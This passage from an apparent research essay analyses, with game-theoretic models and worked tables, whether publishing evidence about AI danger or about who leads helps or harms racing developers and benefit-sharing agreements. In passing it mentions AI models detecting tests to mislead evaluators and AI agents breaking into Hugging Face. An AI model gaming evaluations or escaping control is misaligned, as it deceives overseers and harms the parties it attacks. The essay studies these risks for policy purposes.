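Even without a public report, the developers would find it hard to stay ignorant. Suppose each can run a free and perfectly accurate test, and both pace whenever doing so is an equilibrium. A developer that tests alone paces if danger is high and races if it is low, for an expected payoff of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4. Its rival, which still does better by pacing, gets 3.2. If both test, they are back to 3.6 each.

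| | Rival does not test | Rival tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does not test | 4, 4 | 3.2, 4.4 |
| Developer tests | 4.4, 3.2 | 3.6, 3.6 |

Each developer does better by testing, whatever its rival does, yet both would prefer that neither tested, so the decision to test is itself a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the possibility that a test reveals a fault the developer can fix, which gives real developers a further reason to test.

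The developer that tests alone gains from knowing more. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that this is true in general. Examples in which a player suffers from being better informed usually compare the equilibria of two different games, one with the information and one without it. If we treat both situations as parts of one larger game, a player who alone becomes better informed cannot end up worse off. In the developers' case, the harm comes from what the other side does with the information.

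### The turning point

Whether disclosure helps depends on what the developers would have done without it. Let p be the probability of high danger. As before, developers with no further evidence can pace only if p is at least 2/3. Below that, both developers race, and each expects p × 1 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − p. If the danger level is disclosed and they then pace under high danger, each expects 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p.

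For example, when p is 0.5, ignorance gives 1.5 and disclosure gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. The table assumes that the developers pace whenever pacing is an equilibrium.

| Probability of high danger | Without the report | With the report | Effect on each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 (race) | 3.0 | +1.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 (race) | 3.2 | +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 4.0 (pace) | 3.4 | −0.6 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 (pace) | 3.6 | −0.4 |
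| 0.95 | 4.0 (pace) | 3.9 | −0.1 |

The largest gains from publishing the report come just below two thirds, and the largest losses come just above it. The gains are larger because below two thirds the report can prevent a race, while above two thirds it does harm only if danger is low, which is the less likely case. Someone deciding whether to publish without knowing which side of two thirds the developers were on would therefore have some reason to publish. Publishing part of the evidence can sometimes do better than publishing all of it or none.

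These figures also depend on the developers choosing the better equilibrium, and they may not. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at a probability of 0.8, and it remains one if the report confirms high danger.

| What they do at 0.8 | Without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| Pace in doubt, and pace if danger proves high | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Pace in doubt, but race even if danger proves high | 4.0 | 1.2 |
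| Race in doubt, but pace if danger proves high | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Race in every case | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The third row is at least as plausible as the first. A developer that is unsure whether danger is high should pace only if it is at least 83 percent sure that its rival will, but once both know that danger is high, 67 percent is enough. If unsure developers both paced 60 percent of the time and otherwise both raced, they would average 2.88. With disclosure, they would average more than that if they both paced more than 70 percent of the time once they knew that danger was high.

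A report can do this kind of harm only if developers are holding back and it leads them to stop doing so. In the two bottom rows, the developers are already racing, and the report either helps or changes nothing. Those rows look closer to the situation in late 2026, since there is no public sign that AI development has slowed. Good news would become more dangerous if the leading developers began to hold back.

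### Harm without a choice of equilibrium

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out that a player can lose from information even when there is only one equilibrium before it arrives and one after, so the existence of two equilibria does not explain the whole problem. *The Power of Signaling* (2020) gives a simple case with two players. One combination of actions gives 1 to one player and a larger amount, say 9, to the other, and each player is equally likely to get the larger amount. While neither knows who will get it, the combination is worth 5 to each, and both go along with it. If they find out first, the player who would get 1 backs out, and together they get just over 2 instead of 10. This is close to the Hirshleifer effect, in which news of who will win or lose arrives before people have agreed to share the risk.

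In some games, better information makes the best outcome available to everyone. Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues prove this in *Positive value of information in games* for games in which one set of payoffs is best for every player once they have the better information. The high-danger table has this property, since neither developer can get more than the 4 that both get from joint pacing, but the low-danger table doesn't, because a developer who races alone gets 6. So developers who were sure they were in some kind of stag hunt, and were unsure only how severe the danger was, would have much less to fear from finding out.

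Rivals that deal with each other repeatedly have more to lose from news about the future. The threat of an endless race, which could sustain pacing in the RAND model, works only if continued cooperation is valuable. *Public information in Markov games* (Kloosterman, 2015) studies games whose payoffs change from round to round. It finds that, under a condition on the shape of the payoffs, more informative public signals about future rounds can only shrink the set of payoffs that symmetric equilibria can support. If developers learned today that cooperation would soon be worth little, the threat of losing it would no longer deter them from racing.

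### When people lean too hard on a public report

In the 0.8 case, once the developers know the truth, they make a choice that is bad for both. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, found a different kind of loss, which arises even though everyone would choose correctly if they knew the truth. Their model builds on John Maynard Keynes's comparison of financial markets to a newspaper beauty contest, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick.

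Each person in a large group chooses a number a. They want it to be close to an unknown quantity θ, such as the true value of an asset, and also close to the numbers that everyone else chooses. Person i's payoff is

−(1 − r)(aᵢ − θ)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄).

Lᵢ is the average squared distance between person i's number and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of Lᵢ over the whole group. The weight r, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching each other compared with being right.

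Subtracting L̄ makes matching a zero-sum contest. Anyone who gets closer to the crowd than average gains only what others lose, so the second term sums to zero across the group. The group's welfare therefore depends only on how close people's numbers are to θ.

Nobody knows θ, but everyone sees the same public reading of it, and each person also sees a private reading. The errors in these readings are independent. The precision of a reading is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let m be the precision of the public reading and n that of each private reading. Someone who cared only about estimating θ accurately would give the public reading a weight of m/(m + n) and their private reading a weight of n/(m + n).

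But each person's best choice is (1 − r) times their estimate of θ plus r times their estimate of the average choice. The public reading is a better guide to the average choice than a private one, because everyone else has seen it too. Take r = 0.75, m = 1.25 and n = 10. Based on accuracy alone, the public reading should get a weight of 11 percent. If everyone gave it that weight, each person would want to give it 19 percent, to stay closer to the others. If everyone did that, each would want to give it 23 percent, then 27, and so on. The weight converges to 33 percent, three times what accuracy alone would justify.

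To find this weight in general, call it w. If everyone else uses w, a person's best weight on the public reading is rw + (1 − rw) × m/(m + n). In equilibrium this must equal w itself, which gives

w = m/(m + (1 − r)n).

The expected loss is the average squared error of people's choices. The public error contributes w²/m and the private errors contribute (1 − w)²/n. Substituting the equilibrium value of w gives

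loss = (m + (1 − r)²n)/(m + (1 − r)n)².

The table applies this formula with r = 0.75 and a private precision of 10.

| Public precision | Weight it deserves | Weight people give it | Loss with deserved weight | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no public reading) | 0% | 0% | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1.25 | 11% | 33% | 0.089 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 33% | 67% | 0.067 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 50% | 80% | 0.050 | 0.068 |

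A weak public reading raises the loss by a third, although people would have gained from it if they had used it sensibly. This happens even though each person is responding in the best way to everyone else. The group breaks even only when the public reading's precision reaches 5. More precise private readings always help in this model.

Morris and Shin were thinking partly of official statistics. They mention that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials thought errors in the monthly ones were making financial markets too volatile.

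The calculation assumes that people keep second-guessing each other until they give the public reading a weight of 33 percent. In this example, the reading does harm only if its weight exceeds 22 percent, so people who stopped at 19 percent would still gain from it. Cornand and Heinemann's players also stopped short of the equilibrium weight, which suggests that the harm in practice is smaller than the formula implies.

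### How likely is the harm?

Other economists took the result as a warning against openness at central banks. Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that the model supports openness in almost every realistic case. Making the public reading slightly more precise does harm only if m/n is below (2r − 1)(1 − r). That expression is positive only when r is above one half, so for harm to occur, people must care more about matching each other than about being right. Its maximum is 1/8, when r is 0.75, so their private evidence must also be more than eight times as precise as the public evidence. Svensson thought this very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on studying the economy than any private firm does.

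The figure of eight applies to improving a public reading that people already have. Publishing a first public reading does harm if m is below (2r − 1)n. With r = 0.75, private evidence only has to be more than twice as precise as the public reading for this to happen. If the two are equally precise, publishing always helps.

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions in their reply. They added that the precision public information needs to be worth publishing can still be high, since it approaches the precision of the private evidence as r approaches 1. They also questioned the assumption that public and private errors are independent, because a mistaken conventional wisdom could affect both.

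In their example of shared errors, r is only 0.5, too low for any harm under the original assumptions. Two people have private readings that share some of their error. A central bank can publish either a reading with unrelated errors or an estimate that can be twice as precise but repeats some of the shared error. The expected loss is 0.347 with the reading and 0.389 with the estimate, so the more precise publication does worse. Both are better than publishing nothing, which gives an expected loss of 0.5.

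In *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, James and Lawler (2007) took a less favourable view of openness, finding that the original warning becomes considerably stronger if the central bank acts on the economy directly as well as making announcements.

Svensson's argument about central banks does not easily apply to AI. A laboratory can test systems that outsiders have never seen, so its private evidence could well be eight times as precise as a public report, which requires a typical error only about 2.8 times smaller. Shared errors are also likely, since laboratories and outside evaluators often use similar tests, and a model that can detect when it is being tested may mislead them all. If the beauty contest were a good model of an AI race, the harm it predicts from public information would therefore deserve more attention there than in monetary policy.

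### Do rivals want to match each other too much?

How good a model the beauty contest is depends on its assumption that matching is worthless to the group. Svensson kept that assumption, but Angeletos and Pavan (2007) relaxed it in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*. They studied a broad class of games in which many people choose an action based on public and private evidence. For each game, they compared how strongly people want to match each other with how strong that desire should be for the group to do best.

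In the beauty contest, the private motive to match is r and the best level for the group is zero. People want to match more than is good for the group, so a signal that helps them match can be harmful. Angeletos and Pavan contrast this with firms investing in a new industry, where each firm's return rises with total investment. If the private motive to match is 0.3, for example, the best level for the group is 0.6, because a firm that invests more also raises other firms' returns and does not count that benefit. These firms match too little. Errors in public news still move their investment, but more precise public information always makes them better off on average.

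AI restraint under high danger resembles the investment case. Suppose one developer is pacing and the other switches from racing to pacing. The switching developer's payoff rises by 1, from 3 to 4, while the other's rises by 5, from −1 to 4. The motive to match a pacing rival is therefore much too weak, so a public report that strengthens it is useful.

The motive to match a *racing* rival is too strong, because a developer that switches from pacing to racing when its rival is already racing gains 2 but costs the rival 2, so the pair gains nothing. A public report could still do damage if it led each developer to expect the other to race. This danger differs from the one in the beauty contest, and neither that model nor Angeletos and Pavan's can be used to measure it, because both have only one equilibrium.

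In the 0.8 case, information did harm because people choose badly even when they know the truth. Angeletos and Pavan also explain when this happens. In one of their examples, firms respond to news about two kinds of return on investment. The first kind benefits everyone, and better information about it always helps. A fraction λ of the second kind comes at other firms' expense, so the best response for the group is only 1 − λ times as strong as the response firms choose. Firms that know about this return overreact by λ, while firms that know nothing about it underreact by 1 − λ. Information about it therefore does harm when λ is more than one half.

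News that danger is low is similar to this second kind. A developer learns from it that racing alone would now raise its own payoff by 2, from 4 to 6, but the rival would lose 4. Joint pacing gives each developer 4 in both tables, so the pair would do best to ignore the news. News that danger is high has the opposite effect, because it brings each developer's own interest closer to the interest of both.

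The beauty contest model is therefore a poor reason to keep evidence of danger from rival developers. The model applies better when laboratories copy each other only to avoid standing out. If each laboratory set its safety thresholds near the industry average to avoid looking reckless or timid, one flawed public estimate could shift all their thresholds in the wrong direction.

### Fewer tests, and leaders with followers

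Later models drop the assumption that people's private evidence stays the same when public evidence improves. A laboratory that can read a good public report may spend less on its own tests. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) finds that when people want to match each other, they cut back so much that they know less in total. In the beauty contest, this makes harm more likely than when private evidence is fixed. But it also saves people the cost of gathering evidence, and publishing nothing is never the best policy. A companion paper, *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (Ui, 2022), considers a publisher that does not know what private evidence costs other people. In the beauty contest, making the public evidence more precise always improves this publisher's worst case.

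Whether public information does harm can also depend on who follows whom. Unlike Morris and Shin, Murayama (2026), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, counts the benefits of matching as part of welfare. He finds that public information then helps if everyone has equally strong ties to others, however strong those ties are, but can do harm if a small, tightly connected core has many followers.

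In his simplest example, Bob and Carol try hard to match each other, and Ann tries to match Bob. Bob and Carol rely heavily on the public signal, so Bob's choices reflect its errors, and Ann must either copy those errors or fail to match him. The signal can leave her worse off only if private evidence is more than about four times as precise as public evidence. A few leading laboratories that watch each other closely, with smaller developers trying to keep up, would form a similar network.

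In all these models people want to be near each other, while in a race they want to be ahead. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2015) study contests in which players spend effort to win a prize that is worth the same to each of them, and find that public information can help or hurt the players, depending on how the curvature of their effort costs changes as they try harder. A general claim that openness helps or harms rivals in a race would therefore need evidence about how their costs rise as they speed up.

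## Can evidence about who will win destroy agreements to share AI's benefits?

Rivals in a race can agree in advance to share the prize because none of them wants to risk ending up with nothing. But this reason to agree weakens as they learn who will win.

Insurance works the same way. Suppose lightning will destroy one of 100 houses next year, at a cost of $300,000, and nobody knows which. If each owner pays $3,000 into a fund, the fund covers the loss exactly. Now suppose a perfect forecast identifies the house before anyone has paid, and nothing can be done to protect the house. The other 99 owners no longer have a reason to contribute, and the hundredth bears the whole loss. Before learning whose house it was, owners who dislike risk would all have preferred that nobody publish the forecast. Publishing it after they had paid would have done no harm.

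This loss is the Hirshleifer effect, named after the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). In his main example, everyone will have 200 units of corn if next year is good and 80 if it is bad, and people can trade claims to corn in either kind of year. Someone who secretly learns that the year will be good can sell his claims to bad-year corn, which he knows are worthless, and buy 133 more units of good-year corn. If everybody learns it, nobody will buy the worthless claims, and everyone ends up with the 200 units they would have had anyway. The information can therefore make one person richer at the others' expense without making the group as a whole any richer.

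Public news is useless but harmless there because everyone has the same corn. It does harm when people face different risks and have not yet traded. Hirshleifer concluded that risk-averse people in that position would pay a well-informed outsider to keep quiet.

### Splitting a prize of 100

Suppose two developers are equally likely to win a prize of 100, and the loser gets nothing. Both are risk-averse, so they value each extra unit less than the one before. We can represent this by making the value of any sum its square root. If they compete, each has an expected value of ½ × √100 + ½ × √0 = 5. If they agree to split the prize equally, each gets a value of √50, or about 7.07.

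Now suppose public evidence reveals the winner before the developers sign. The winner can get 10 by keeping everything, so it refuses to share. The loser would accept almost any terms but has nothing to offer in return. Each developer had an even chance of winning before the news, so the prospect of such news lowers its expected payoff back to 5.

Weaker evidence does less damage. Competing is worth 10p to a developer with probability p of winning, and an equal split is worth 7.07. The developer will therefore accept an equal split until its chance of winning exceeds about 71 percent, after which it wants more than half. In general, it needs at least 100p², and its rival needs at least 100(1 − p)².

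| Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite needs at least | Underdog needs at least | Left to bargain over | Equal split acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 | Yes |
| 70% | 49 | 9 | 42 | Yes |
| 80% | 64 | 4 | 32 | No |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 | No |
| 99% | 98 | 0.01 | 2 | No |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 | No |

Some unequal deal remains possible until the winner is certain, but the evidence still lowers the utility a developer can expect before it knows whether it will be the favourite or the underdog. If the favourite has an 80 percent chance of winning, dividing the remaining 32 equally would give it 80 and the underdog 20. The developer's expected utility is then (√80 + √20)/2, or about 6.71, instead of the 7.07 it would get from an equal split.

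The more the parties dislike risk, the stronger the evidence about who will win has to be to destroy a deal. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers the United States and China competing for a decisive advantage that would give the winner 10,000 units of resources and leave the loser with 1. It assumes that each country values every tenfold increase in resources equally, which makes them more risk-averse than the two developers. Both then accept an equal split as long as neither has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning. A developer that valued every unit equally would gain nothing from the insurance a deal provides, and would refuse an equal split if it thought it was even slightly ahead.

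*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that the incentive to sign an agreement may depend sensitively on this gap. Nobody knows how to convert a seven-month lead into a probability of winning. But if American officials thought the lead gave them an 80 percent chance, and valued the prize as the two developers do, they would already refuse an equal split.

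These calculations assume that the rivals agree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, each demands at least 56, and no deal is possible. Public evidence that they are evenly matched would then make an agreement possible.

Rivals who are this confident may be eager for such evidence even if it isn't worth its cost, because each expects it to favor them. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run, but knowing which horse is fastest is worth only $5 to society. The owners will still pay for the race together if each expects to win.

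### Why losing the deal can restart a race

An agreement to share also gives each side less to gain by winning. In RAND's model, the high-danger table is based on prizes of 7 for the winner and 1 for the loser. If the winner had to hand over 1.5, the prizes would be 5.5 and 2.5. The two sides would still get 4 each if both paced and 1 each if both raced, but a side that raced alone would get 2 instead of 3, and a side that paced alone would get 0 instead of −1.

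Under high danger, a developer would need to be only one-third confident that its rival will pace if the agreement is in place, compared with two-thirds confident otherwise. Two developers who each thought the other had a 50% chance of pacing would therefore pace with the agreement and race without it. Evidence that led one of them to pull out of the agreement could restart a race, even if the evidence contained no new information about danger.

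Other models support this. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the smaller the winner's advantage, the less harmful a loss of control has to be before a mutual pause can be stable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* identifies conditions under which the fear of coming second makes firms deploy AI too early. Those conditions disappear if rivals split the gains equally.

(Knowing who is ahead can also change how carefully developers work, whether or not they have agreed to share anything.)

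### Danger to everyone and danger to one

Evidence of danger need not destroy a sharing agreement. Suppose a public report shows that a disaster has a 30 percent chance of destroying the prize, whoever wins. Splitting the prize is then worth 0.7 × 7.07 = 4.95, and competing is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Both values have fallen by the same proportion, so the two sides still have the same reason to share, and the equal split still survives until one side has a 71 percent chance of finishing first.

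Evidence that one developer's method is unsafe is more disruptive than evidence of a flaw in a method both developers use, because only the first is also evidence about who will win. If a flaw forces one developer to start again and raises its rival's chance of winning to 80 percent, the rival will no longer accept half the benefits.

The same event can be evidence of a shared danger or evidence about who will win, depending on the observer. Rivals who thought the Hugging Face attack could have happened to any leading laboratory learned about a danger they shared, while those who blamed OpenAI's security and knew that OpenAI had paused part of its training had some reason to think that a competitor had fallen back.

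### Proposals to sign before anyone knows

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that collaboration should start while people still don't know who will benefit most from it, according to *Superintelligence 28*, part of a reading group's guide to the book. This is difficult because few people take the project seriously at that stage. He suggested starting with a principle that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity.

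Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, propose an insurance-like scheme to redistribute some of the gains from AI. They argue that people are risk-averse about power as well as money, since most would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 percent chance of controlling ten people's lives. They also argue that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI will bear her share of the risk, so fairness requires that she get a share of the benefits. This fairness argument is equally strong after the winner is known, but the winner then has less to gain by accepting it.

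*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the insurance argument to the United States and China, which could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins. It argues that a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources is worth more than a 20 percent chance of having everything. With the square-root values used above, the guaranteed share is worth more than twice as much.

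*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the best-known proposal for companies. A firm that signs the clause promises to donate a significant part of any extremely large future profits from AI to good causes. The promise costs little when the firm signs, because such profits are unlikely for any one firm.

Bostrom later suggested, in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), that the companies building AGI should encourage investors around the world, including rival governments, to buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. A government that owned part of a rival's leading company would get something even if its own companies lost. As with the lightning forecast, investors are insured if they buy before the evidence arrives, but once it does, the winner's shares will be expensive.

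Shares are the most widely adopted of these arrangements. Bostrom pointed out in June 2025 that Alphabet and Meta were already publicly traded and that large investors from friendly countries could probably buy into the private labs. Anthropic has also decided to go public. But Bostrom admits that this level of investment is not enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects, and the United States might still refuse to sell them its best systems.

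The agreements that companies and governments reached in 2026 do much less. The White House accord covers internal controls and audits. The American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss AI's benefits as well as its risks, but announced no rule for dividing the benefits. The Windfall Clause would bind firms only if they signed it, and none of the joint statements from 2023 to 2026 included such a pledge.

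### Deals with a known leader

Some agreements do not depend on ignorance of who will win, because they give the leader something other than insurance. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a race in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research in return. The leader gains a safer world with less competition.

If the leader offered to pay the laggard to stop racing, neither side would trust the deal. If the leader paid in instalments, it would have no reason to continue once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. If it paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology works better because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. When the prize for finishing first is high, this works only if the gap between them is neither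 too small nor too large.

The closest real example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to seek them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only 9 have. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also contributed, and that critics think civilian assistance helped spread weapons technology.

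*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise suggests sharing AI resources to attract countries that are not at the frontier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical, less friendly bargain in which the United States is far ahead, China threatens war, and the United States agrees to develop AI slowly under Chinese monitoring. The deal might also give China older American models or a share of American growth. As long as the threat is credible, the leader has a reason to share even though it knows it is winning.

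*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) is the most direct challenge to the Hirshleifer effect. In its model, a leader with a rival close behind neglects safety to stay ahead. Suppose the leader values a rival's victory half as much as its own, and its lead is so small that it accepts a 50 percent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize. If the prize is worth 1, the leader's expected payoff is 0.5. Now suppose every firm has promised to donate 62.5 percent of the prize, and the leader values donated money at 60 percent of money it keeps. Winning matters less to every firm, and by the model's formula the leader can now be completely safe. It gets 0.375 from the money it keeps and 0.375 from the money it donates, for a total of 0.75.

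This leader knows it is ahead and still does better with the clause than without it. Bova and colleagues find that firms that learn each other's capabilities rarely want to abandon the clause, though the leader would like to weaken it. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would be safe without the clause, because it gains nothing from the clause and loses part of the prize.

The Hirshleifer effect therefore seriously threatens agreements whose main purpose is insurance, but it is a smaller threat to agreements that also make the leader safer. A real agreement would probably provide some insurance and also make the leader somewhat safer.

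### When the news is worth more than the insurance

Even a pure insurance agreement may be worth losing if the news is useful enough, as Hirshleifer himself recognised. If farmers can change what they plant, a public forecast increases the harvest, and that gain has to be weighed against the lost insurance.

Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021), in *The Two Faces of Information*, study people who cannot write enforceable insurance contracts. These people can still reduce their risk by selling risky property before anyone knows its value, or by changing how much they work once they know it. Public information helps them adjust their work, but it ends the trade in risky property. In the model, public information does harm overall when people gain little by adjusting their work and can trade cheaply.

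Suppose early warning lets the losing developer move its staff and chips into another business. On average, the two developers do better with the warning than with an equal split only if that business earns the loser more than about 17, or a sixth of the prize. A company that could build useful products on a rival's model might earn that much, but a government that feared losing its independence might not.

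The effect of public news is harder to predict when contracts cover only some risks. Gottardi and Rahi (2012) explain in *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets* that if people can trade against every risk, public news that arrives before they trade cannot make them all better off. If they can trade against only some risks, news also helps them make better use of the contracts they have, and everyone may gain or everyone may lose. An AI agreement would certainly cover only some risks, because two countries can divide revenue much more easily than military power.

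Private knowledge can also prevent an agreement, because a developer that knows it is behind will be keen to share, so its rival may treat an offer as a sign of weakness and refuse. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2015), in *On Positive Value of Information in Risk Sharing*, find a related problem among countries that insure each other against bad years and are free to leave the arrangement. Each country knows something about its own future income and has a reason to understate its willingness to share. Better public information still destroys some insurance, but it also makes that willingness harder to hide. When private information is precise enough, this benefit outweighs the loss. Laboratories know far more about their own progress than outsiders do, so making some of that information public might make a sharing deal easier to reach.

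### Would the winner pay?

A developer that signs early and wins has the same reason to refuse to share the benefits as one that never signed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that once superintelligence exists, the winner will have no incentive to share power. Bova and colleagues note that a firm with enormous profits might disrupt the legal proceedings against it. They find that a leader prefers to keep the clause, but this applies only while the race is still on. Afterwards, the winner has already benefited from a safer race and has only the payment left to make.

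An unreliable promise can still be useful. Suppose the two developers in the high-danger table think there is a probability h that the winner will hand over the 1.5 it promised. Each will then pace if it thinks its rival will pace with probability at least (2 − h)/3. This threshold is one third if both are certain the winner will keep its promise, and two thirds if both are certain it won't. If each thinks its rival is 50% likely to pace, both will pace as long as h is at least one half.

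Companies can use courts, but great powers have no higher authority to appeal to. Forethought suggests several substitutes:

- The two countries could grow in step, so that neither ever gets far enough ahead to break the deal safely. They might even leave themselves open to attack, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences.
- They could sign for a limited period, though each might then race to be in a stronger position when the agreement came up for renewal.
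- They could build AI systems that punish any breach, including one by the country that owns them, or jointly create a military force for that purpose.

Forethought is more hopeful than not that something like this could work. But most of these methods require each side to see what the other is doing, and a country might be able to build the decisive technology in secret. The AI systems enforcing the deal would also be new and largely untested when the two sides had to rely on them.

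Signing early is also risky, because people may give away something they do not yet understand. Forethought notes that Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s, and most citizens quickly sold theirs for very little to better-informed buyers. It suggests capping how much anyone can commit in advance and letting a trusted arbiter cancel deals that were clearly unwise when the parties made them. But a winner who did not want to share could use a cancellation clause to contest the agreement.

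A promise to make a single large payment after the race is the hardest to trust, because by then the loser has nothing left to withhold. If rivals buy shares now, or the leader hands over technology every year, the winner has less to pay at the end. Governments can still seize shares, so Bostrom proposes spreading a company's data centres across several countries, where other governments could take them over if the host country broke its word.

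## Does publishing who is ahead make a race more dangerous?

Evidence of danger often also reveals capability. When OpenAI explained how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, rivals learned both that the agents were hard to control and how good they were at hacking. News about capability can change how careful developers are even if they learn nothing new about the danger.

### When the best performer always wins

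*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability x, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk.

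A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is enmity, a number between 0 and 1. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 both choose full safety if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each then has an even chance of winning and an expected utility of 0.5. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win about 55 percent of the time, but only 90 percent of those wins would succeed, so its expected utility would fall slightly, to 0.494.

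If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. A capable team will probably win anyway, so it has less to gain by cutting corners. A weak team takes more risk because it can win only against an even weaker rival.

If both teams' capabilities are public, only the gap between them matters. At this level of enmity the laggard has nothing to lose, so it will drop all its safety work if that would win the race. The leader can prevent this only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead. With capabilities of 1.5 and 1.4, that means a safety level of at most 0.1.

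| Risk of disaster | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities 1.5 and 1.4 | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| Capabilities 1.5 and 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Publishing who is ahead makes the distant pair safe but the close pair extremely dangerous. Even the leader of the close pair is worse off, as its expected payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.1.

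Average risk is higher when information is public because close races, which are then dangerous, are more common than races between two weak teams, the only dangerous ones when information is private. The difference grows as capability matters more. If μ is 10, the average risk is 1.3 percent with private information and 9.7 percent with public information.

Lower enmity can reverse the result. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56 percent when information is private and 42 percent when it is public, because a laggard that doesn't much mind losing puts less pressure on the leader. Total ignorance, where teams don't know even their own capability, is never riskier than either, but a leading laboratory in 2026 is very unlikely to be in that position.

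### When the laggard might get lucky

In that model, the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the set-up but made winning uncertain. Two states compete, and the chance that one wins is

1/(1 + exp(−m × its lead in score)).

The number m measures decisiveness. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 55 percent of the time if m is 2, 65 percent if m is 6, and 88 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the original one.

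Under public information, two states with exactly equal capabilities each choose a safety level of 2/(m × enmity), up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, they are completely safe if m is 2, but run an 80 percent risk if m is 10. The same equations give these risks for the two pairs in the example:

| Decisiveness, m | Capabilities 1.5 and 1.4 | Capabilities 1.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 8% |
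| 10 | 79% | 18% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 0% |

When luck matters a lot, a team that is narrowly ahead gains little from cutting corners, so publishing the size of its lead does little harm. When that information stays private, the danger changes more slowly as luck becomes more important, because the typical winner is well ahead of the loser and a bit more luck barely changes its chances.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare average risks with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44. Public information is safer than private information when decisiveness, m, is below 6, and more dangerous above that. Even above 6, the difference can be small. In the limit where the higher score always wins, the original formulas give a risk of about 49 percent in both cases at these settings. The old warning about publicity therefore applies only when decisiveness and enmity are both high, and it is strongest when capability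 varies widely.

They illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States saw that it had a close rival in space. It revived a delayed satellite project and launched a satellite four months later. In the missile race, the Soviet Union boasted about its arsenal but kept the real numbers secret. The United States believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, while the Soviet Union had 4.

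The missile case supports only half of the argument, the claim that a state which wrongly thinks it is behind will take risks. American officials learned from the true numbers in 1961 that the United States was far ahead, but it did not relax, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 missiles.

### Does a distant laggard become careful?

The paper describes publicity as persuading distant rivals to compete less, but its equations are less reassuring when enmity is high. In the limit of unlimited decisiveness, a laggard that is hopelessly behind chooses a safety level of 1 − enmity, which is only 0.1 when enmity is 0.9. It is the leader that competes less, and the laggard's low safety does no harm because the laggard never wins. In the table above, when m is 2, all of the 8 percent risk for the distant pair comes from the laggard's occasional victories.

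Other work also suggests that a laggard's restraint depends on hostility. In the model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an earlier model, by Stafford and others, in which a larger gap raises the risk when hostility is high. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, trailing players tended to take more risks, but this is only weak evidence on this point because a player who was behind could often still catch up.

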